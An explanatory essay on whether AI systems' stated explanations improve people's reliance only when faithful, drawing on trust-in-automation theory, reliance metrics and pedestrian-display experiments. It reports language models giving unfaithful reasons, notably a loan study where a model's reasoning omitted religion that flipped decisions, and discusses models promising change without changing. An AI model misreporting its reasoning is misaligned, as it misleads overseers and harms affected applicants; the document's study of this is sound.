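# Does an AI system's stated explanation improve reliance on it only when the explanation matches what the system does?

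## What is appropriate reliance, and what can it mean for an explanation to match a system?

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person, such as a doctor considering a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer considering a suggested refusal. Because the advice is sometimes wrong, that person has to judge when to follow it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry that people follow such advice too readily or too seldom back to the computer decision aids of the 1980s. Designers have tried many remedies since, and a popular one is to show an explanation beside the advice. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain almost any answer in fluent prose, but the reasons they give can differ from what produced the answer.

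Suppose a loan officer gives a language model an application and asks for a recommendation. The model recommends refusal, and its stated reason is that the applicant's income is too low for the sum requested. But income had little effect on the recommendation, which would switch to approval if the form had a different postcode and was otherwise unchanged. The officer sees only this form, the recommendation and the stated reason, so can't tell that the postcode mattered.

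Researchers have found real cases much like this one. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, on 2,500 loan applications, each in paired versions that differed in the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, adding a single sentence about religion reversed the decision. In the model's reasoning, the same debt-to-income ratio was a decisive obstacle in one version and was outweighed by good credit in the other. Among the pairs where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. A postcode could have a similar effect because it can indicate race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found that language models still set noticeably different interest rates when direct mentions of race were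 removed but an indirect indicator, such as the borrower's university, remained.

### Trust and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who in 2004 described it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude that a questionnaire can measure trust, but experimenters have to observe reliance, for instance by counting how often people change their minds after seeing a recommendation.

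The officer who follows the model and refuses the loan has relied on it, whatever her attitude to it. She may distrust the model but follow it because her manager would ask why she didn't. She may also trust it in general but overrule it on this application. In the experiments in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how far they relied on a system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. Attitude and behaviour are therefore related loosely enough that an explanation could change one and not the other.

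More trust is not good in itself, either. Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, points out that most studies ask people to rate their trust in a model after seeing an explanation and count a rise as success, without being able to tell whether the model deserved it. If the loan model does sort applicants by postcode, an explanation that lowered the officer's trust would be a success. Miller proposes deliberately varying the system's quality and checking whether the explanation steers people towards the better version and away from the worse one.

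Researchers want people to rely on a system appropriately, which means following it when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's actual capability, does not prevent either error. Someone who correctly believes that a model is right 70% of the time has well-calibrated trust but may still not know which 30% of its recommendations to reject.

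"Right" here describes only the advice, not how the system reached it. If the applicant would have defaulted, the refusal was right in this sense, even though the postcode produced it and the stated reason was false. It may still have been unfair or unlawful, but the usual measures of reliance don't cover that. The advice and the explanation can each be right or wrong independently, which Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note only as an extension of the main ways of measuring reliance. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so a bank seldom learns which refusals were right. Experimenters therefore prefer tasks with a known answer.

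### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numerical weights adjusted by training on text. Given some text, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. This procedure produces both the word "refuse" and the sentence about income, but nothing in it ensures that the sentence describes the calculation that produced the word.

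A self-explanation is a model's own verbal account of why it gave an answer, and it matters when the model writes it. Many current models generate a reasoning trace, from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens long, before they answer. The model calculates its answer from text that includes this trace, so the trace can influence the answer. But that text also includes the application form, so the postcode can affect the answer, or the course of the trace, without the trace mentioning it. Arcuschin and colleagues observe that even when a model needs its trace to solve a task, the trace need not contain everything the model uses.

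Developers who build on the leading commercial models do not get the raw trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, part of the company's technical documentation, describes the readable text as a summary written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return no trace text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary available on request. Even if the trace mentions the postcode, the summary could leave it out.

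A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer is fixed. When the officer types "why?", the model continues a conversation that already contains the refusal, and a good continuation makes the refusal look reasonable. Sometimes the explanation comes from a different system than the advice. For *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), researchers gave ChatGPT a customer review with the label "genuine" or "deceptive" and asked it to explain, in under 50 words, why the label applied. Such a request will usually produce a justification for either label. The explanation may help a reader, but it cannot be a record of how ChatGPT chose the label, because the researchers supplied it.

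### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it accurately reports what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the plausible explanation beside it for the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is unfaithful, it may be the worst kind to give the judge.

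They also advise against asking people whether an explanation is faithful. Anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so a reader's approval measures only plausibility. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read leaves out most of what happened inside the network and would fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

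US lending rules require something close to faithfulness, though they don't use the word. In April 2024 the CFPB, the federal consumer-finance regulator, restated that a lender's reasons for a refusal must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". An officer who copies "insufficient income" from the screen into the refusal letter would be giving a reason that fails this test, even if it sounds sensible.

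### Four things "matches" can mean

In the strictest sense, an explanation matches a system when it is faithful, meaning that it reports the computation the system actually performed. The usual test is to change one input, such as the postcode, while keeping others, such as income, the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Such tests are better at catching unfaithful explanations than at confirming faithful ones. If changing the postcode changes the recommendation and the explanation never mentions the postcode, the explanation has left out something that mattered. But if the recommendation stays the same, it may still depend on another item on the form that nobody thought to change.

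A looser requirement is that the explanation let a reader predict what the model will do with other inputs. Researchers test this by forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe. People see an input and the explanation, then guess the model's output without access to the model. Someone who reads "income too low" will expect a higher income to bring approval and a new postcode to change nothing, and in the loan case the second expectation is wrong. An explanation can still predict most outputs while naming the wrong cause. In a city where low incomes and certain postcodes nearly always go together, "income" would predict most of the model's recommendations quite well, but it would fail for a well-paid applicant in a poor district.

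An explanation may also match only in the sense that it supports the answer, meaning that its reasons, if true, count in favour of the recommendation. "Income too low" does support a refusal. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) distinguishes support from faithfulness because an argument for an answer can be good regardless of how the model reached that answer. Support is also easy to produce. In the religion case, the same debt ratio served to justify both approval and refusal. But a reader can check for support using only what is on the screen. If the text praised the applicant's ample income and then recommended refusal, the officer could notice the mismatch. She may not check, however. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports earlier research finding that people tend to scrutinise an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.

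In the last sense, explanations match a system if they are convincing only when its answers are right. This is a pattern over many cases, so no single explanation can show it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind its answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would be false as a report of the computation. Explanations can also be faithful without matching in this sense. A model that always truthfully named the postcode as its reason would be faithful on every form, but its explanations would look the same for right and wrong refusals.

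### Measuring reliance

The simplest measures of appropriate reliance are two acceptance rates. R is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and W is the share of incorrect ones they accept. Perfectly appropriate reliance means an R of 100% and a W of zero. A high W indicates overreliance, and a low R indicates underreliance. The difference, R − W, is called discrimination, and it is zero for anyone who accepts every recommendation or rejects every one.

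In an example with invented figures, a model is right on 70 of 100 loan applications and wrong on the other 30. One group of loan officers reviews the applications without explanations, and then a comparable group reviews them with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Right recommendations accepted | 42 of 70 (60%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
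| Wrong recommendations accepted | 9 of 30 (30%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct final decisions | 63 of 100 | 67 of 100 |

The officers now trust the model more and accept more of its recommendations, but they are no better at telling a good recommendation from a bad one. They still make more correct decisions. With a yes-or-no choice, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right decision, so accuracy is pR + (1 − p)(1 − W), where p is the share of recommendations that are right, R is the share of right recommendations the officers accept, and W is the share of wrong ones they accept. If R and W both rise by d, accuracy changes by d(2p − 1). With p at 0.7 and d at 0.1, the officers make four more correct decisions per hundred. If the model were right on only 40 applications in a hundred, the same shift would lead to two fewer. An explanation that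 merely makes people more compliant therefore raises accuracy when the model is right more than half the time and lowers it when the model is right less than half the time. If a study reports only final accuracy, readers can mistake the quality of the model for the quality of the explanation.

In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People also accepted the advice more often, but this increase did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and the paper warns against taking the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

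Acceptance rates don't show whether a person who accepted right advice recognised that it was right or already thought the same. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have participants decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. They count only the cases where the person and the system disagree at first. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases with a wrong first decision and right advice in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with a right first decision and wrong advice in which the person kept their decision.

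Suppose the loan officers, judging alone, had been wrong on 35 of the 70 applications where the model was right, and right on 25 of the 30 where it was wrong. Suppose also that they never change a judgement the model agrees with. Then 35 of the 42 correct recommendations they accepted without explanations matched their own judgements, and they corrected only 7 of their 35 mistakes, an RAIR of 20%. With explanations, RAIR doubles to 40%, but RSR falls from 84% to 72% because the officers give up more of their own correct judgements for bad advice.

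Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. The explanations highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, and the experimenters arranged for its advice to be wrong on half the reviews. With explanations, RAIR rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, just at the usual threshold of statistical significance, while RSR changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so the change in RAIR would not have shown up in the trust questionnaire. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR but lower RSR, the same trade the invented officers made.

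Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies up to 2025 that measured it objectively. Ten used overall acceptance of right and wrong advice, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third scheme. Two-step studies differ from ordinary use, where few people write down their own answer before they consult a chatbot.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, raise the more basic objection that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can contradict itself. The loan officers got 60 cases right alone and 67 with advice and explanations, while the model got 70. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, which suggests underreliance. But they also accepted 12 wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues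 separate how often people side with the system when they disagree with it (11 times in 60 without explanations, 21 in 60 with them) from whether they do so in the right cases. They compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who knows the odds in every case, and with a second ideal who also knows the odds but must side with the system as often as the real people do. The gap between the two ideals is the loss from relying too much or too little. The gap between the second ideal and the real people is the loss from choosing the wrong cases.

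An explanation doesn't help that ideal decision-maker, because she already draws everything useful from the form and the recommendation. Explanations can improve reliance only because real people fall short of this ideal. A loan officer, for example, has usually not seen enough of the model's decisions to know how much to trust its recommendations on a given kind of form.

### Necessary, or sufficient?

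Whether an explanation improves reliance only when it matches the system is one question about necessity, with another about sufficiency close behind it.

If a match is necessary for improving reliance, then an explanation that misreports the system should never help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and a single well-documented exception would disprove the claim. The punctuation-mark system shows that an exception is conceivable, at least if "matches" means "is faithful". We need experiments to find out whether the explanations that language models actually write ever work that way.

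If a match is sufficient, an explanation that fits the system should reliably raise discrimination. Suppose the loan model had truthfully cited the postcode. An officer who knows what postcodes can stand in for might look at the form again, but one who thinks they are a reasonable guide to risk might accept the refusal with more confidence.

The answers to both questions can depend on what "matching" means. If it means that an explanation is convincing only when the answer is right, then a match is enough to improve reliance almost by definition, provided that people act on what convinces them. This is much less obvious if matching means that the explanation supports the answer or allows good predictions. It is least obvious if matching means faithfulness, because the officer can't directly see whether an explanation is faithful.

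## What does Lee and See's account of trust predict about explanations?

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as part of a larger account of why people rely on machines too much or too little. It opens with examples of both. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let the ship drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. None of these machines produced explanations in words, so applying the account to a language model's explanations requires extending it.

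### From information to reliance

Lee and See centre their account on a chain from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They treat trust as the attitude in this chain. The loan officer starts with information about the model, such as the bank's description of it, her colleagues' gossip, the recommendations she has seen and the reasons on her screen. From these she forms beliefs, for example that the model weighs income sensibly, and the beliefs lead her to trust it to some degree. Her trust, her workload, the risk she perceives and her confidence in her own judgement together shape whether she intends to follow the recommendation. She may still not act on that intention, perhaps because she runs out of time.

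An explanation enters at the start of this chain, so its effect on reliance can weaken at every later step. The user's self-confidence is especially important. In experiments by Lee and his colleague Neville Moray, operators who trusted themselves more than the automatic controller tended to work by hand, while those with little self-confidence tended to use the controller. Lee and See also describe a study of a car navigation aid, in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. An explanation could therefore change how much a new loan officer relies on an AI system without changing how much an experienced one does.

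Reliance also affects trust, because using a machine produces new evidence about it. People who don't use a machine learn little about it, so they have no reason to trust it more. People who do use it see it work, trust it more and may watch it less closely, and so can miss its occasional faults. Similarly, Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that operators checked automation more often when they distrusted it. Two people with slightly different first impressions can end up at opposite extremes, one always using the machine and the other never using it. If so, an explanation that makes a good first impression could affect reliance long after people stop reading the explanations.

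The feedback loop works less well in lending than in a factory. An operator who switches a pump to automatic control soon sees whether the pump runs properly, but a loan officer who follows a recommendation to refuse a loan rarely finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust can be well calibrated on average even when individual judgements are poor. Suppose the officer uses three models that are right on 50%, 70% and 90% of applications, and she expects them to be right on 65%, 70% and 75%. Her average expectation is correct, but her trust varies much less than the models' capability, which Lee and See call poor resolution.

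Lee and See use "specificity" for how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. With high functional specificity, the officer might trust the model to read payslips but not to value property. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes with the model's capability from one moment or situation to the next. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a partly self-driving vehicle trained on a lot of data from highways but little from cities. Its passengers should trust it more on the highway.

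Telling right answers from wrong ones requires very high temporal specificity, because trust has to rise and fall from one recommendation to the next. An overall accuracy figure can't produce those changes, since it is the same for every application. The officer gets a new explanation each time, so explanations could produce them, but only if those for right and wrong recommendations differ in some way that she can see. It is often unclear from experiments whether such a display has worked. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed attempts to calibrate trust and found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what they could conclude.

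### Performance, process and purpose

Trust rests on three kinds of information, which Lee and Moray distinguished in 1992. Performance information describes what a machine does and how reliably. Process information describes how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose information describes why its designers built it. For the loan model, these might be a record of how many approved borrowers repaid, an account of how the model weighs income, and a statement that the bank intends it only for small personal loans. People also infer one kind from another. The officer may conclude that the method is sound because the repayment record is good, or expect good results on unfamiliar applications because the method is sound.

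The loan officer will read "income too low" as process information, which is useful for what she can infer from it about cases she hasn't seen. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe the first stage of trust as an accurate mental model that lets an operator understand and predict a system's behaviour. Sanneman and Shah point out, however, that a robot can be good at a task and bad at explaining it. For example, it might classify objects accurately but explain poorly which factors affected the classification. They want users to have information about both abilities. The loan officer would then need two track records, one for the model's recommendations and one for its reasons.

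Lee and See's most important claim for explanations is that if "inferences are inconsistent with observations, then trust will likely suffer". They call this inconsistency a failure of correspondence. Trust also suffers if the inferences people draw from performance, process and purpose conflict with one another, which they call a failure of coherence.

Suppose the officer reads that an applicant's income was too low and infers that the model is strict about income. The next day it approves someone with a lower income and an otherwise similar form. Her inference doesn't correspond with what she has observed, so she should trust the model less. Now suppose the bank has told her that the model ignores where applicants live, but an explanation mentions the postcode. Her trust should fall here too, even if no recommendation has surprised her, because the stated process doesn't cohere with the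 stated purpose.

This claim concerns what a person infers and observes, so the computation inside the machine matters only if it leads to something the person notices. When the postcode decides the recommendation and the stated reason is income, an officer who sees only that one form has nothing to compare the reason with. Correspondence and coherence both appear intact, and the theory doesn't predict that her trust will fall. If the explanation correctly gave the postcode as the reason, it would contradict the bank's assurance, and the officer would trust the model less than if the explanation had been false.

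Lower trust doesn't necessarily improve reliance either. When the officer notices a bad reason, her doubts help her if the recommendation is wrong, but may lead her to reject good advice if it is right.

There is little direct evidence for coherence. Lee and See cite a 1978 study by John Gabarro, which found that trust suffered particularly when managers' actions contradicted the intentions they conveyed. Lee and See advise caution in applying such findings about people to machines, which have no intentions, but add that people may still attribute intentions to a machine, particularly one that speaks.

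There is more evidence about correspondence, and it comes from studies of machines. A small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. People continued to rely on faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. Operators could also lose trust in a machine that performed well if it didn't behave as they expected. Surprise seems to cause much of the loss of trust, so a truthful explanation of a weakness might protect trust in the cases the weakness doesn't affect.

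### How trust follows faults

Lee and Moray's experiments used a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that participants in the 1992 study ran two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The researchers introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually.

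Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the three φ terms determine how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random variation.

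As a simplified example of the equation with invented numbers, suppose a fault immediately lowers trust by 2 points, and 60% of any loss carries over to the next trial. If the fault lasts only one trial, the loss shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, 0.72 and then 0.43 over the next three trials, leaving about a fifth of the original loss. If the fault continues, the loss grows towards 5 points. In the experiments, however, trust declined under a continuing fault only until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. The equation has no term for that understanding, which an explanation of the fault might supply.

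Lee's dissertation extended the work from trust to reliance. A time-series model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the three automatic controllers (Lee and See report 60% to 86%). The model combined trust with the operators' self-confidence and each person's standing bias for or against automation, so these figures do not reflect trust alone. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results.

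Operators were also fairly precise about what they distrusted. A fault in one controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. They achieved this functional specificity without any verbal explanation, by watching which pump malfunctioned.

It isn't clear how far these results generalize. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation needs measures of performance and faults designed for this particular plant, and that nobody has explained why trust should be a simple weighted sum. Lee and See also draw on a 1996 study by Bonnie Muir and Moray, which used a similar plant, for the findings that unpredictable faults are especially harmful and that a machine's worst behaviour has the most influence on trust. The study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*,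 lists one attempt to repeat it, from 2021, with the outcome "failed". Participants in these experiments could also see the effects of a fault in the plant's output, but someone reading a chatbot's reasons may see the equivalent only months later, or never.

A later equation by Gao and Lee fits explanations better, because the input is what the operator believes about the machine:

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + sB(n) + random variation

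B(n) is the operator's current belief about the automation's capability, and s, a number between 0 and 1, is how quickly trust moves towards that belief. The preference for automatic over manual control is trust minus self-confidence. In this model, a false explanation that raises B affects trust just as a true one would, until the operator sees something that changes her belief.

### Analytic, analogical and affective routes

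People can take in information about a machine in three ways. When the officer thinks analytically, she weighs the evidence and asks whether an income of this size really makes the loan unsafe. When she thinks analogically, she places the model in a familiar category. If its reasons sound like those of an experienced underwriter, she trusts it roughly as she would trust one. When she responds affectively, she feels confident or uneasy about the model. Lee and See regard trust as ultimately affective. They argue that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse, and that careful analysis takes effort people often can't spare.

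A verbal explanation can act through all three. Its content gives the officer process information to analyse, but its tone and fluency may also reassure her before she has considered whether the content is true. Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, discuss a shortcut that other researchers call the explainability heuristic. People who use it assume that a system able to explain itself must be capable, without thinking about what the explanation says. Liao and Sundar expect such shortcuts to be more common among people who lack the knowledge or motivation to examine the explanation. Many of the people who most need help with a decision would be in that position.

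Lee and See's 2004 review includes a case in which false information changed how people responded to a machine. People generally react more slowly to warnings after false alarms. In an experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing, even though the alarm system was no more reliable.

The way a display looks can have a similar effect. In an online survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as quick responses, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. Pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. Lee and See conclude that trust often depends on surface features with no obvious link to what a system can do. Language models easily produce the concrete, well-organised details that, according to Lee and See, tend to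 increase trust.

Surface features can also help if designers tie them to reliability. In a signal-detection experiment by Montgomery and Sorkin, the brightness of each information source indicated its reliability, and participants gave more weight to the more reliable sources. Brightness doesn't explain how a source works, but it helped because it varied with how much people should trust the source. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary punctuation marks would help for the same reason.

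People will probably trust a computer more if designers give it the social cues of a human speaker. Lee and See warn that these cues may also lead people to attribute human characteristics to the machine, and so expect things of it that it can't do. If a human colleague says "I refused because the income was too low", the officer can usually assume that the colleague at least considered the income. She may assume the same of a model that produces the same sentence.

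### Eight predictions

Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". They recommend showing a machine's past performance and purpose, and revealing its intermediate results in a form operators can understand. They also suggest simplifying its algorithms. In some circumstances, a less capable machine that people understand may serve them better than a more capable one they don't.

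Lee and See's account leads to the following predictions about explanations. "Stated" means that Lee and See make the claim about automation in general, and "inferred" means that the claim follows from their model but they don't make it.

1. Showing people how a system works can make their trust more appropriate, if they can understand what they see. (Stated, with the warning that making the information available is not enough.)
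2. Trust falls when what people infer from an explanation conflicts with what they see the system do. (Stated.)
3. Trust falls when an explanation conflicts with what people believe about the system's purpose or past performance. (Stated.)
4. If nobody detects that an explanation is unfaithful, it raises trust as much as an equally plausible faithful one. (Inferred.)
5. Fluent, concrete explanations raise trust whether or not the answer is right, so people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. (Stated for the effect of displays on trust; inferred for explanations and for acceptance.)
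6. Explanations improve discrimination only if people can see a difference between those that accompany right answers and those that accompany wrong ones. (Inferred.)
7. After a visible mismatch, trust stays lower for several cases, even if the later explanations are sound. (Inferred.)
8. Explanations change reliance less among people who are confident in their own judgement. (Inferred.)

According to the theory, then, an explanation doesn't have to be faithful to improve reliance. An unfaithful one could improve it by varying with the reliability of the answer, as brightness did. A faithful explanation may also fail to improve reliance, because people may not understand it or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lee and See still expected that revealing a machine's process would usually help, but that expectation depends on an assumption they didn't state.

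### Where a process display comes from

In a factory, a display of intermediate results normally takes its content from the process. If a screen shows the flow rate that a pump controller is aiming for, the controller is using that number. The display may be confusing or out of date, or a sensor may have failed, but operators don't have to wonder whether the number was made up to sound sensible while the controller uses a different one. Lee and See had little reason to spell this out in 2004. They considered displays that mislead through their form, and they noted Joachim Meyer's distinction between machines that sound an alarm when something is wrong and machines that signal normal operation, which require people to act if the signal stops. They did not consider a machine that writes a plausible account of its own process.

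A language model can do this. Strictly speaking, its sentence about income is performance information, because it shows how well the model can write a reason, but the officer takes it for process information. A reasoning trace is closer to a true intermediate result because it can influence the answer, but it can also leave out the postcode.

This also weakens coherence as a check. Agreement between a pump's display and its behaviour is some evidence that both are correct, provided they come from separate measurements. But if a model writes its explanation to suit an answer it has already given, the two will nearly always agree, and the officer can learn very little from that. The predictions about visible conflict may still hold, but they will apply less often, because users of language models can rarely see the conflict.

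Liao and Sundar come closer to making the assumption explicit. They separate a model's actual qualities from the cues users judge them by, and they set three conditions for a good cue: its creator must use it truthfully, it must reflect a real quality of the model, and it must lead users to well-calibrated trust. The truthfulness condition concerns the creator's intentions, so an honest developer could meet it and still release a model whose explanations are unfaithful. Those explanations would not reflect a real quality of the model, at least as evidence of how it reached an answer.

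They also borrow an argument from evolutionary biology that a signal tends to be reliable if producing it would be too great a burden for an animal that lacks the quality it advertises. They therefore recommend cues that require developers to spend money or effort, such as independent audits and certification. By that standard, a language model's explanation of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is good, because the model can write a persuasive reason for a bad answer as easily as for a good one.

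### Chiou and Lee's revision

John Lee has since revised his aim for designers, and in *Trusting Automation*, Chiou and Lee (2023) argue that they should support a continuing process of trusting rather than try to maximize trust or even calibrate it. Earlier research mostly treated the person as a supervisor who receives information from a machine and decides whether to use it. Chiou and Lee argue that with more capable systems, people also influence the machine, and the two may have to resolve conflicting goals. They analyse this relationship through the situation in which people decide, the signs people interpret, the sequence of interactions and the strategies that develop.

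The central concept for Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee (a different Lee) is responsivity, which they define in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* as the capacity to foresee which responses would be useful and to give them, across different circumstances and in light of the goals at hand. They argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough for people and AI systems to work together well in the long run. One of their preliminary criteria is that a responsive machine should alert its user in good time when it lacks the resources for a task. An attached document about its limits would not be an adequate substitute.

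The revision shifts attention from a single explanation to an exchange. The officer might reply that income shouldn't matter for a loan this small, and then watch what the model does on the next application. That gives her a chance to observe a failure of correspondence, which she couldn't do by reading one explanation. Evidence for this approach is limited so far. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Chiou, describe the relational theory as still conceptual and say few empirical papers have tried to build models on it.

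A system's response to an objection can be superficial, just as its explanation can. A language model can produce a polite reply to the officer's objection, with a promise to give income less weight, while its next recommendation still depends on the postcode. She would have to compare its later recommendations with that promise to find out whether anything had changed.

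## What happens when a machine's message contradicts its visible behaviour?

A pedestrian can see within seconds whether a driverless car's behaviour matches its message, whereas a loan officer would need many applications to compare a model's explanations with its decisions. Several research groups have put displays on real or simulated automated cars to show pedestrians whether the car will stop, and some have deliberately made the display wrong. These experiments are probably the closest to a direct test of Lee and See's prediction that trust falls when people's inferences conflict with what they observe.

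### Three meanings of "explicit" and "implicit"

Road-traffic researchers call a car's speed and braking implicit signals, and anything separate from its movement, such as a driver's wave or a display, explicit signals. Trust researchers also use these terms, or the ideas behind them, in other ways.

Research on warnings, including Joachim Meyer's work from 2001, distinguishes responding to an alarm from responding to its absence. Meyer called acting on an alarm "compliance" and carrying on because no alarm has sounded "reliance", a narrower use of the word than Lee and See's. Car displays raise the same issue, because a car that isn't going to stop can show a message saying so or leave pedestrians to infer it from the lack of one. *Investigating the Need for Explicit Communication of Non-Yielding Intent through eHMIs* compared the two approaches in videos shown to 25 people. Both worked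 better than having no display, and people's crossing decisions did not differ significantly between them.

Merritt and colleagues use "explicit" and "implicit" in a third sense, to describe people's attitudes to automation. People can report their explicit attitudes but may not be aware of their implicit ones. Users may therefore be unable to say accurately why they trust a system as much as they do.

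The road-traffic meaning is the most useful one for explanations. A language model's stated reason is an explicit signal, and the pattern in its recommendations is an implicit one. Meyer's contrast matters too, because an explanation that mentions only income can lead the officer to infer that the postcode played no part. Merritt's distinction matters mainly for method. If people don't know why they trust a system, their own reports that an explanation persuaded them are weak evidence that it did.

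### One wrong display in twelve

In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) put 18 people in virtual reality, where each decided 12 times whether to cross a street in front of an automated car. A display on the car's grille showed a green walking person if the car was going to stop and a yellow hand if it wasn't. The display was always right for nine participants and wrong once, in the ninth trial, for the other nine. Some of the second group saw the green person on a car that drove on, and the rest saw the yellow hand on a car that stopped.

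In all 207 trials with a correct display, people crossed on green and waited on yellow. In the nine trials with a wrong display, everyone waited. The people who saw the green person must have waited because of the car's movement, while those who saw the yellow hand waited even though the car was stationary and told the experimenter that the hand was the reason. All nine behaved as if they would cross only when both the display and the car's movement indicated that it was safe. That rule prevents overreliance on a false green person but causes some needless waiting.

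Average ratings of safety, trust in the display and confidence in the car all dropped sharply in the ninth trial and recovered in the tenth. The evidence for this drop is weak because it consists only of average ratings from nine people. The paper's significance tests compare the two groups over all 12 trials rather than the ninth trial alone, and overall the group that saw a wrong display was more confident (4.01 out of 5, against 3.56) and felt safer. The tests therefore can't show that the malfunction lowered either rating.

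Seven of the nine participants hesitated during the mismatch, but only two of the nine later said that the car had not behaved as they expected. People can apparently respond to a contradiction and then fail to report it. Participants also lost confidence in the whole car, not just its display, whereas the operators in Lee and Moray's study distrusted only the controller that malfunctioned.

### When people follow the light

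*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment in which many people did follow a false signal. Sixty people each made 50 crossings in a simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could walk freely in a projected street. The car had a pulsing band of light around it. The consent form told participants that the light meant the car was yielding, and that an unlit car might or might not yield.

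The light came on 18 times in the first 36 trials and was right every time. In trial 37 it came on, but the simulated car kept going at 30 miles an hour. Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 (36%) were on the road when the car passed, and some were far enough out for it to hit them. Others had stepped out but retreated in time, so the 36% understates how many people initially followed the light.

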